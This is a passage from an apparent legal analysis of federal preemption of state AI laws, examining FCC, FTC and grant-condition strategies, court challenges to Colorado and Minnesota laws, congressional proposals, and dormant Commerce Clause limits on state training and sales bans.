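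The FCC would have trouble showing that it has authority over AI. Congress gave it authority over communications, and Bullock argued that court decisions place AI systems outside the two relevant legal categories, "telecommunications services" and "information services". He cited Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supported preemption but concluded that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FCC couldn't bar states from regulating broadband in areas where the commission had given up its own authority. If the FCC can't regulate AI developers, it probably can't stop California from regulating them.

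Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia also oppose it. In December 2025 they asked the FCC not to preempt their AI rules, according to *New BEAD*, a post on the telecommunications consultant's blog POTs and PANs. The group included Arizona, Tennessee and Utah, so the opposition wasn't limited to states run by Democrats.

The FTC has a better starting point, because Congress did give it power over unfair and deceptive business practices. It argues that a state that forces a company to change a model's truthful answers is forcing the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. On July 1 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement along these lines. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposal treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration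 targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law the proposal named.

EPIC replied on July 31, "The FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law." That is slightly too broad, since a valid FTC rule could displace a state law that made it impossible to comply with the rule. But a policy statement isn't a rule, and Bullock noted that a statement alone generally can't preempt state law. Courts have also been wary of letting the FTC override states. In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule against certain state limits on optometrists because Congress hadn't clearly authorized the commission to regulate states acting as lawmakers.

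The FTC's argument also has a substantive problem. A company that changes a hiring model to reject fewer qualified women hasn't obviously lied to anyone, particularly if it tells customers about the change. Under President Biden, the FTC had suggested that selling a racially biased algorithm could itself be an unfair or deceptive practice. The same statute can hardly require a company both to remove a bias and to keep it, so a court would have to decide which reading is correct.

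Even if the FTC won this argument, it would have little effect on the training ban or the sales ban, because neither makes a developer change a model's answers. A developer can comply by building a smaller model or not offering the large one.

### Money as a substitute for preemption

Trump's threat to withhold grants doesn't require the federal government to displace any state law. A state could still enforce its ban but might lose money for doing so. Bullock thought this part of the order had the most potential to affect state legislation.

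The order targets the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The Trump administration cut the program's construction costs, which left about $21 billion unspent. States had hoped to use this "non-deployment" money for other purposes, but Trump directed the Commerce Department to deny it to states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

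It is doubtful that federal law allows this. Congress controls federal spending, so an agency can add a condition to a grant only if the statute that created the grant authorizes it. Bullock found nothing in the BEAD statute that appears to give the administration unlimited discretion to withhold money for goals unrelated to broadband. The administration answers that the goals are related. According to the order, a patchwork of AI rules undermines the program by threatening the growth of applications that depend on fast networks. POTs and PANs objected that the same reasoning would let the government withhold money over state rules on any other online service that uses a lot of broadband.

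A recent case favors the states. In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled against the Department of Transportation's attempt to make its grant recipients help enforce immigration law. The judge found that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the Constitution's limits on federal spending conditions. Bullock thought states could plausibly make all three arguments about the broadband money, though he declined to predict the result.

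Other courts have sided with the executive. In 2020 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld immigration conditions on a Justice Department policing grant because it found that the statute authorized them. Whether a condition on AI is lawful could therefore depend on the grant. It would be easier to defend in a grant for AI research than in one for rural internet. This matters because the federal government gives states and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary.

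The government hasn't clearly tested any of this so far. In March 2026 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, delayed its guidance to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*. A September notice covered only homes and businesses the program had missed. The agency said it would address other uses once it knew what that work would cost. The steps described in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* could take up to 277 days, so states might not get an answer until mid-2027. States were still waiting on September 30, when senators pressed the agency, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

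A state can give up some of its power to regulate by signing a grant agreement, even when no statute takes that power away. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that advocacy groups urged California this fall to refuse $1.4 billion in broadband money because they feared that the conditions would preempt state regulations. It isn't clear whether those regulations included AI laws.

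The delay itself may put pressure on states. A poor rural state could drop an AI bill because it can't afford to wait years for a court to release its money, even if it would eventually win. California and New York can more easily do without the money. The threat might therefore work best on conservative states, where legislators also have political reasons to avoid a fight with Trump.

### The challenge to Colorado's AI Act

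The federal government first went to court against a state AI law in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act, SB24-205, was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It would have required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and mortgage lending, to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". On April 9, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. Its six constitutional claims were mainly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*.

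On April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit. It was the department's first intervention in a case against state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado was violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The state would require companies to prevent unintended differences in results between groups, such as races or sexes, which the department considered a form of compelled discrimination. The state would also exempt systems that treat people differently to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

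Neither argument would help much against a training ban, because a limit of 10^27 operations doesn't classify anyone by race or sex and applies to every developer in the state. The department's claim also didn't depend on preemption, even though Trump had told the task force to consider it. Its lawyers may have thought equal protection suited this law better, or doubted that any existing federal statute preempted it.

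The parties soon agreed to pause the case. On April 27, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines and gave xAI until 28 days after the state adopted final regulations or a replacement law to seek an injunction. Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI for any violation until 14 days after the court ruled on that request. The court didn't decide whether the act was valid.

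On May 14, before any court had ruled on the original act, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notice to consumers. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. Polis had criticized the act long before the lawsuit, and had even supported federal preemption as a way to get rid of it, so the suit probably added pressure to an effort already under way.

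### A ban that survived its first test

The administration lost a later case in Minnesota, where the legislature had banned AI tools that turn images of clothed people into realistic nudes, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The filing was hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance that it wouldn't target state laws protecting consumers and children.

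Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4, and xAI appealed the same day. Frank called the state's choice to ban the tools "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*).

This is the closest existing case to the sales ban, because Minnesota forbids companies to provide a kind of AI tool rather than only regulating how people use it. But the ruling is narrow, because Frank relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing until nearly three months after the governor signed the law and on its failure to show irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A frontier developer facing a sales ban in Indiana could sue promptly, and it would have stronger evidence of harm, since the ban would keep its most capable product from every customer in the state.

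## Could Congress forbid states to restrict AI?

Congress could almost certainly stop Texas from enforcing a training ban and Indiana from enforcing a sales ban. The law would have to regulate AI companies, because the Constitution doesn't let Congress give orders to state legislatures. Members of Congress have proposed blocking state AI restrictions several times since 2025, but none of the proposals has become law.

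### The commerce power

Congress can regulate economic activity that, added up across the country, substantially affects interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court applied a federal drug ban to two Californians who used home-grown marijuana for medical reasons, as their state allowed. The Court reasoned that home-grown marijuana could affect the national market. Congress's power to regulate a frontier developer that sells its product nationwide is much clearer. Congress could probably regulate even a company that trained a very large model only for its own use.

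The Court has set some limits on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. It struck down a federal ban on guns near schools in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) and a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence in *Morrison* (2000), because neither law regulated economic activity. It would be hard to argue that a data center doesn't involve economic activity. Drafters still tend to state a bill's connection to interstate commerce. The *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill from July 2026, describes its purpose as federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce".

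### The anti-commandeering rule

The more serious limit is the anti-commandeering rule, which bars Congress from ordering states to pass, keep or enforce laws. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't make local police chiefs run background checks on gun buyers.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court extended the rule to federal orders not to pass a law. A 1992 federal law forbade most states to authorize sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to repeal its own ban on betting at casinos and racetracks. The Court struck down the federal law. It saw no meaningful difference between ordering a state to pass a law and ordering it not to, because either way Congress would control what the state legislature does.

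Ordinary preemption also stops states from legislating, so the Court gave a two-part test for when that is allowed. The federal provision must rest on one of Congress's powers, and it must be best read as regulating private parties, either by restricting them or by giving them a right. A provision worded as a command to states can still pass. The Airline Deregulation Act bars states from regulating fares, but the Court read it as giving airlines a right to set fares free of state control. The betting provision could not be read that way, because it neither prohibited betting nor gave anyone a right to offer it.

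The rule also protects states that want more AI development. Congress could ban superintelligence nationwide and send federal inspectors to a cluster in Texas, but it could not make Texas adopt the same ban or have its police carry out the inspections.

### A moratorium with no federal rules behind it

Suppose Congress passed a one-sentence law forbidding states to enforce any law regulating AI models for ten years. A state would argue that this is an order to legislatures, like the betting law, and sets no rule for AI companies that a state law could contradict. The companies would answer that it gives them a right to build and sell AI without state interference, as the airline law gave airlines a right to set their own fares.

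The companies' answer is probably better. A moratorium would free companies from state restrictions, whereas the betting law stopped states from permitting an activity and so gave no one any new freedom. Congress also did this on a smaller scale in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred new state taxes on internet access without creating a federal tax in their place. But the airline law followed forty years of federal regulation, and the Supreme Court has never considered a moratorium covering a whole technology that Congress had left unregulated.

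Congress could remove most of this doubt in two ways. It could state the right explicitly, for example by providing that any person may train and sell AI models free of state restrictions. Or it could put duties on developers, such as publishing safety plans, and forbid states to add to them. Both approaches regulate private parties and should pass the *Murphy* test easily.

A moratorium would be legally weakest where it interfered with a state's control over its own agencies, for example by blocking a law that limits how state police use AI. Such a law governs the state itself, so no private party needs a federal right to be free of it. Courts might avoid the constitutional problem by reading the moratorium narrowly. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that stopped states from barring "any entity" from offering telecommunications services.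 It held that Missouri could still bar its own cities from offering them, because Congress hadn't clearly said otherwise.

### Paying states not to regulate

Congress can also offer states money on the condition that they don't restrict AI. It has more freedom to do this than the agencies carrying out Trump's order on state AI laws, because it can write the condition into the grant itself.

The main case on conditions attached to federal funding is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of federal highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. Under *Dole*, the spending must serve the general welfare, and the condition must be clear, relate to the program's purpose and not require the state to violate the Constitution. The offer also may not be coercive. The Court found no coercion in *Dole*, where South Dakota stood to lose less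 than half of one percent of its budget.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that Congress had coerced states by threatening to take away all their Medicaid money if they refused to expand the program, which provides health coverage to people with low incomes. An average state could have lost more than a tenth of its budget, and Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head".

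An AI condition on broadband money would be much closer to the condition upheld in *Dole*. The Senate's 2025 version attached one to $500 million in new funding, or roughly $10 million per state. Relatedness would be the harder issue, since a limit on training runs has little to do with laying cable in rural counties. States could also object if Congress attached the condition to money they had already accepted on other terms. A state that turned the money down could keep its training ban.

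### From ten years to three

The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of a large budget bill. Republicans used that bill because the Senate could pass it by a simple majority. Senate rules limit such bills to provisions that affect the budget, so the Senate version tied the moratorium to broadband money. Supporters also renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted laws of general application and cut its length to five years (Bullock, *AI Federalism*, 2025). The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

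Republicans tried again that November. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating new preemption language and hoped to add it to the annual defense authorization bill. The final bill left it out. Bullock predicted at the time that any new moratorium would need real federal AI policy alongside it, because an ordinary bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Republicans would need seven Democrats to join them.

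The next major proposal followed that pattern. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow safety frameworks, much as California's SB 53 does, and to hire federally licensed auditors. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and help enforce the rules, but the draft doesn't commandeer them because they could decline.

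In exchange, states would lose, for three years, the power to make or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the auditing and transparency duties would also expire after three years. If Congress then did nothing, the federal duties would end and existing state laws would probably become enforceable again, since preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

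### What the draft would displace

The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate the deployment, offering and use of models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft also preserves general laws and common law remedies, such as product liability claims.

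| State or local action | Amended 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Blocked | Blocked |
| Sales ban | Blocked | Unclear |
| City ban | Blocked | Probably allowed |
| SB 53 | Blocked, with no federal replacement | Blocked, with similar federal duties in its place |
| Suit against a developer under general nuisance law | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

The training ban is the easy case because the definition includes training. The city ban limits deployment, so a company could obey it by refusing customers in Bloomington without changing how it builds models. Indiana could still override the city ban.

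A sales ban restricts "offering", which the draft leaves to the states, but it applies only to models trained with more than 10^27 operations, so it depends on how a model was developed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, warns that courts may treat such a ban as a restriction on development. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), which concerned a California law against selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk. Federal law barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that didn't follow it.

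Indiana would have two good replies. The meat law had no exception for rules about offering a product, and a developer could obey Indiana's ban by keeping the large model out of Indiana. The second reply would be weaker for California, because a developer could hardly give up the California market. A state could improve its chances by banning the sale of models that can do certain dangerous things, however the developer trained them.

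The same uncertainty applies to a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, like the one New York removed from its RAISE Act. Such a ban limits deployment, but it also governs the decision whether a model is safe enough to release, and the draft counts that decision as development.

Trahan's office names two California laws that the draft would preempt at least in part, one on disclosing training data and one on watermarking. The office describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft doesn't distinguish that from preemption. Bullock expects the clause to go much further and displace Texas's ban on building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, among other laws. The underlying difficulty, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier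 AI Goes Federal*, is that many state laws don't separate development from deployment. For example, a rule on how chatbots treat children may be aimed at the company offering the chatbot but still require changes in training.

Because of the exception for general laws, California's attorney general could continue his nuisance suit against OpenAI and ask a judge to restrict how the company develops and tests its models, even though the state's legislature couldn't pass a training ban. OpenAI would argue that such an order specifically regulates development. The state would answer that nuisance law applies to everyone.

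### Floors and ceilings

Federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed (a "floor") or a maximum that they may not (a "ceiling"). The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require more. The federal rules for medical devices are a ceiling because states may not add to them.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling", Roll Call reported. His criticism is fair for rules on AI development, including training, but the draft would leave states considerable room to regulate deployment and use.

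The Ban Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and two House members proposed in September 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. A federal ban on superintelligence would most naturally set a floor for state laws. No state could permit what Congress had forbidden, but Texas could still set a lower cap on training runs unless the act displaced stricter state laws.

If the federal department proposed in the bill issued a permit for a training run of 10^28 operations in Texas, the developer would argue that Texas's training ban obstructed a federal decision. Congress could settle the matter in advance with a clause preserving stricter state laws.

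### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it would displace state laws that impose new risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, while preserving state authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. A training ban doesn't clearly impose any of those duties. But the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that Congress meant the federal government to decide case by case whether to halt development, and that a permanent state ban would interfere with those decisions.

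Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more favorable to the bill than Carson's response had been to the June draft. The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it doesn't appear to have moved since. Both chambers are very unlikely to pass it before this Congress ends in early January, when it would expire.

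Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. But Democrats are divided. Trahan and two other Democrats backed the June draft, while the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. A bill would also need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. So the most likely compromise is still to impose federal duties on companies in exchange for preempting some state laws, but the parties may fail to agree on one.

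### Should there be one national rule?

The best argument for one national rule is that the most advanced AI systems "are built in one state and used in all 50", as Obernolte and Trahan wrote (quoted by DLA Piper). People who want to stop superintelligence have a strong reason to prefer a federal ban, because a developer can move a training run out of a state that bans it. People who want faster development also have a reason to prefer a federal rule, since without one a large state could set policy for the whole country, including voters who had no say in electing its legislators.

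The federal government can also do things that states can't do well. Bullock notes that Illinois will require audits of frontier developers but has given no agency explicit power to write detailed standards for those audits. Since the developers pay their auditors, he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. He also says xAI can satisfy SB 53 with a bare, general safety framework. A federal agency with the power to set minimum standards could fix both problems.

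The burden of conflicting state laws is a weaker argument for now. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar, and Bullock wrote in 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect put no significant burden on developers. The argument would become stronger if several states adopted bans with different thresholds.

The case for narrow, gradual preemption is that nobody can yet know which AI problems are local. Bullock compares AI to electricity. Cities regulated the industry first, and states began to take over in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. A legislator in the 1880s could not have drawn that line, because power plants could then serve only customers a few miles away. The airline law also left some matters, such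 as airport zoning, to the states.

Congress had about fifty years to work out the division for electricity, which weakens the comparison. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, a slow process could leave the country with no adequate rule when it needs one. But such fast progress would also be a reason to be wary of the June draft, since three years is a long time to stop states from responding to new dangers. Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He considers the draft the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

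He proposes displacing state laws only where Congress has adopted a policy on the same subject. That seems right, and it would treat the example rules differently from SB 53, California's disclosure law. A federal disclosure law could reasonably replace SB 53, but it would be a poor reason to displace a training ban, because Congress would not have decided whether to allow very large training runs. If Congress debated a national limit on those runs and rejected it, the case for stopping Texas from imposing its own would be much stronger.

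## Would a state ban unlawfully burden interstate commerce?

A carefully drafted state ban probably would not unlawfully burden interstate commerce. Without an overriding federal statute, a developer challenging a ban on training or sales would have to rely on the Constitution, and would very likely invoke the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have inferred this limit on state laws from Congress's constitutional power to regulate interstate commerce. It reflects the experience of the 1780s, when Virginia taxed ships arriving from other states and Connecticut put duties on other states' goods.

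Some justices, including Clarence Thomas, have argued that the Commerce Clause does not itself stop states from burdening interstate commerce. Congress can also permit such burdens by clearly authorizing them. A federal AI law could therefore make state bans easier to defend against this challenge, or it could preempt them.

### Three grounds for striking down a state law

The most serious defect is discrimination, which means favoring a state's own businesses by burdening competitors from elsewhere. Courts nearly always strike down laws that do this. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on bringing most out-of-state waste into New Jersey's landfills. A discriminatory law survives only if the state has no other way to serve a legitimate purpose. Maine met that standard in 1986 with a ban on imported live baitfish, because the fish could carry parasites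 and nobody had a reliable way to inspect them.

A law that treats everyone alike can still fail under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state. The company already had a packing shed 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new one. Arizona's only aim was to improve its growers' reputation, which the Court found too slight a reason to justify the cost.

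The third ground, extraterritoriality, is the most disputed. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Court struck down an Illinois law that let a state official block a nationwide takeover offer even if none of the shareholders lived in Illinois. Four justices reasoned that Illinois was directly regulating sales of shares outside its borders. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down a Connecticut law that made out-of-state brewers promise not to charge more in Connecticut than in neighboring states. The Court warned against state laws with the "practical effect" of controlling commerce elsewhere.

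Read literally, that warning would threaten many state laws, including any sales ban that leads a developer to change what it builds in Texas. In *Bounded Extraterritoriality*, Mason and Knoll call both the basis and the application of the doctrine unclear. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, noted that the Supreme Court hadn't applied the test in recent decades.

### The pork case

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The case concerned California's Proposition 12, which about 63 percent of the state's voters approved in 2018. The law bans the sale in California of whole pork from pigs whose mothers were cruelly confined. Each sow must have at least 24 square feet and enough room to lie down, stand up and turn around. The rule applies wherever the farm is, and California imports almost all its pork.

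Two farm groups sued. They estimated that farmers would have to spend $290 million to $348 million on new pig housing and that the cost of raising a pig would rise by 9.2 percent. Processors cut up each pig and send the parts to different buyers, so the groups said that farmers would have to follow California's rule even for meat sold elsewhere. They conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state farms, since it applied equally to California's own.

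All nine justices rejected the claim that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it in practice controls commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many, "maybe most", state laws affect conduct beyond the state's borders. He read *Healy* and two older cases as concerning protectionist laws that tied in-state prices to out-of-state prices. He distinguished *MITE* because Illinois had directly regulated transactions by people with no connection to the state, whereas California regulated only pork that companies chose to sell there.

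Gorsuch acknowledged that courts must sometimes decide where one state's authority ends, and that other parts of the Constitution may help them do so. The American Innovators Network, a group representing start-ups, says in its memo *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025) that it remains unclear which kinds of extraterritorial regulation are allowed, but that out-of-state effects alone don't invalidate a law.

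### How the justices split on balancing

On the farm groups' *Pike* claim, the justices disagreed about whether judges could weigh these costs and benefits at all, and whether the groups had alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

| Justices | Could judges weigh this law's costs and benefits? | Had the farmers alleged a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the suit |
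| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the suit |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the suit |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the balancing go ahead |

A majority agreed with the farmers on each question, but they lost the case because only four justices agreed with them on both. Courts can therefore still apply *Pike* balancing, but a challenger must plead facts that make a substantial harm to interstate commerce plausible. Gorsuch and three other justices concluded that it isn't enough to show that some companies will have to change their methods or leave a market, if competitors may take their place. They relied on *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), in which the Court let Maryland bar oil producers from running gas stations, even though every producer was from out of state.

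Justice Amy Coney Barrett's position matters most for AI. She thought judges couldn't compare farmers' costs with Californians' moral objection to cruelty, but she would have let the suit continue if they had been comparable. A state would defend an AI ban mainly as protection against deaths and economic damage. Judges have weighed that kind of benefit before, so they could be more likely to weigh a safety law's benefits against its burden on commerce than a moral law's. If all nine justices approached an AI ban as they did that case, Barrett could provide the fifth vote to let a challenge proceed. The challenger would still have to show that the burden was clearly excessive.

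### What lower courts have done with technology laws

Federal appeals courts don't appear to have decided how *Ross* applies to a state AI law. xAI raised the issue in its suit against Colorado, invoking both the Commerce Clause and a broader principle that states must respect one another's authority, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*. JURIST reported that the company objected that the act applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place. Colorado replaced the act before the judge ruled on these claims.

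Earlier internet cases depended largely on whether a website could treat one state's visitors differently. Vermont had banned sending sexually explicit material to minors. In *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (2003), the Second Circuit held that the state couldn't apply this ban to websites, because their operators had no practical way to keep Vermonters out. In 2014, the Ninth Circuit rejected CNN's argument that requiring it to caption its online videos would unlawfully burden interstate commerce. The court reasoned that CNN could caption the videos for California visitors and leave the site unchanged for everyone else.

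The extraterritoriality rule still has some force after *Ross*. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit blocked a Minnesota law limiting what drug makers could charge wholesalers for certain drugs that eventually reached Minnesota consumers. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) cites the ruling as evidence that the rule still applies. But Minnesota was controlling the price of sales made outside the state, which is close to what *Healy* forbade. A state that banned large models without regulating prices would have a stronger case.

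### The case against state rules on model development

Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They accept that states may punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud and discrimination, but argue that rules on developing models impose costs on the whole country in return for small local benefits. They mainly criticize the original version of New York's RAISE Act and a California bill on automated decisions.

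They argue that developers have fewer ways to limit these costs than the pork producers had. A company can't prepare a safety plan for New York alone, because the same model serves every state. It often can't raise prices either, since many AI products are free. A developer that releases its weights can't reliably keep them out of New York, so it could be liable there even if it has never dealt with a New York customer. They expect small companies to suffer most, citing a study of Europe's privacy law that found small companies' profits fell by 12 percent, against less than 5 percent for large ones.

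Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, made a similar argument to a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025). He wrote that "a pig is a pig", while a model trained under one state's rules differs from a model trained under another's. In his view, laboratories can't afford fifty training runs, so one state's rule would change the product for everyone. He concluded that regulating the development of frontier models belongs to the federal government and regulating their use belongs to the states. But he has acknowledged, in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, that the constitutional basis for limiting states this way is unsettled.

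Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, called the commerce argument "legally meritless" as applied to the disclosure laws that its supporters usually criticize. He noted that those laws don't discriminate and that the Court in *Pike* distinguished safety regulation from Arizona's attempt to promote its melons. In his view, Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the RAISE Act would do little for safety is a policy judgment that New York's legislature considered and rejected. Even some opponents of state regulation seem to expect courts to agree with him. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) complains of "a clear trend of judicial reticence" since *Ross*.

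Bullock is probably right about disclosure laws, but he slightly overstates *Ross* when he reads it as generally limiting the doctrine to purposeful discrimination. Six justices kept balancing available for neutral laws. A ban on training or sales would also burden developers much more than a duty to publish a safety plan, so his conclusion doesn't automatically extend to such a ban.

### Can a developer vary a model by state?

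Developers will not train a separate frontier model for each state, as Frazier says, but they can change a good deal after training, including a model's filters, its instructions and which customers can use it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that modern platforms can tailor their services to each state's law, and that courts increasingly take this into account.

How hard it is to vary a model from state to state also depends on the rule. If California required one training method and Texas forbade it, a developer couldn't sell the same model in both states. Limits on size don't conflict in this way. A developer that faces a cap of 10^26 operations in one state and 10^27 in another can satisfy both with a model under the lower cap, or offer a smaller model in the stricter state. Developers already sell small models alongside their largest ones.

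Pork may even have been harder to separate by state than AI services. The farmers said they couldn't practically trace each cut of a pig to its buyer, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can check a customer's billing address and rough location. Some people will use a VPN to evade these checks, so a state should require reasonable efforts rather than perfect exclusion.

Open weights are the strongest example for Andreessen Horowitz's argument. If Indiana treated a public release as an offer to its residents, a developer might have to withhold the weights nationwide, and Indiana's law would resemble the Illinois law in *MITE*. Indiana could reduce this risk by penalizing only companies that sell or host the model for customers in the state.

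### Counting the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe

The *Pike* test weighs local benefits, which creates a problem for laws meant to prevent a national catastrophe. Suppose a disaster would cause $1 trillion in damage nationwide, and Indiana, with about 2 percent of the population, would bear $20 billion of that. Suppose also that a sales ban costs developers $500 million a year. If a court counted only Indiana's losses, the ban would have to lower the yearly chance of disaster by 2.5 percentage points to break even. If it counted the whole country's losses, 0.05 points would be enough. The dollar figures are invented, but the fiftyfold difference comes from Indiana's share of the population.

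Indiana would also have trouble showing that its ban reduced the chance by much, so it would do better to emphasize local harms, as Bloomington would, such as an AI agent going out of control inside a hospital's network. The ban's benefits don't have to equal its burden on interstate commerce, because a court may strike the ban down only if the burden is clearly excessive.

Courts don't accept every safety claim. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot double trailers after a trial produced strong evidence that they were as safe as the shorter trucks Iowa allowed. A developer would look for similar evidence that models above 10^27 operations are no more dangerous than models just below. That evidence might be hard to find, because nobody has decades of accident records for such models. The farm groups in *Ross* conceded that states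 may often act on "imperfectly understood" health risks from goods sold within their borders, and a state could argue that the same principle applies to AI.

Perault and Ramaswamy claim that nothing in the RAISE Act or the California bill strengthened protection against unsafe AI. That is hard to accept for the RAISE Act, since they also complain that it could have stopped a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Their criticism of paperwork applies even less to a ban on training or sales, which directly restricts the activity that the state considers dangerous, although the state may be wrong about the danger.

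### Are costs to companies burdens on commerce?

Andreessen Horowitz treats lost revenue, slower innovation and weaker competition as burdens on the national market. But under *Exxon*, the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not "particular" firms or ways of doing business. If Indiana's ban drove out the three largest models and customers switched to smaller ones from other states, interstate trade in AI would continue. Chief Justice John Roberts would count more of the harm. In his *Ross* opinion, he distinguished the cost of compliance from wider damage to a market, in which he included possible harm to the pigs.

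Perault and Ramaswamy draw on that opinion to argue that state rules could make AI products worse. Roberts and the three justices who joined him would have sent the case back to a lower court to do the balancing, so Perault and Ramaswamy overstate the opinion when they write that the four would have invalidated the pork law.

The firm's concern for small companies mostly doesn't apply to either example ban. If a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^27 operations would cost roughly $556 million, which few start-ups could afford. However, a start-up that builds its product on someone else's large model could still lose access to that model in Indiana.

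### Applying the tests to the training ban

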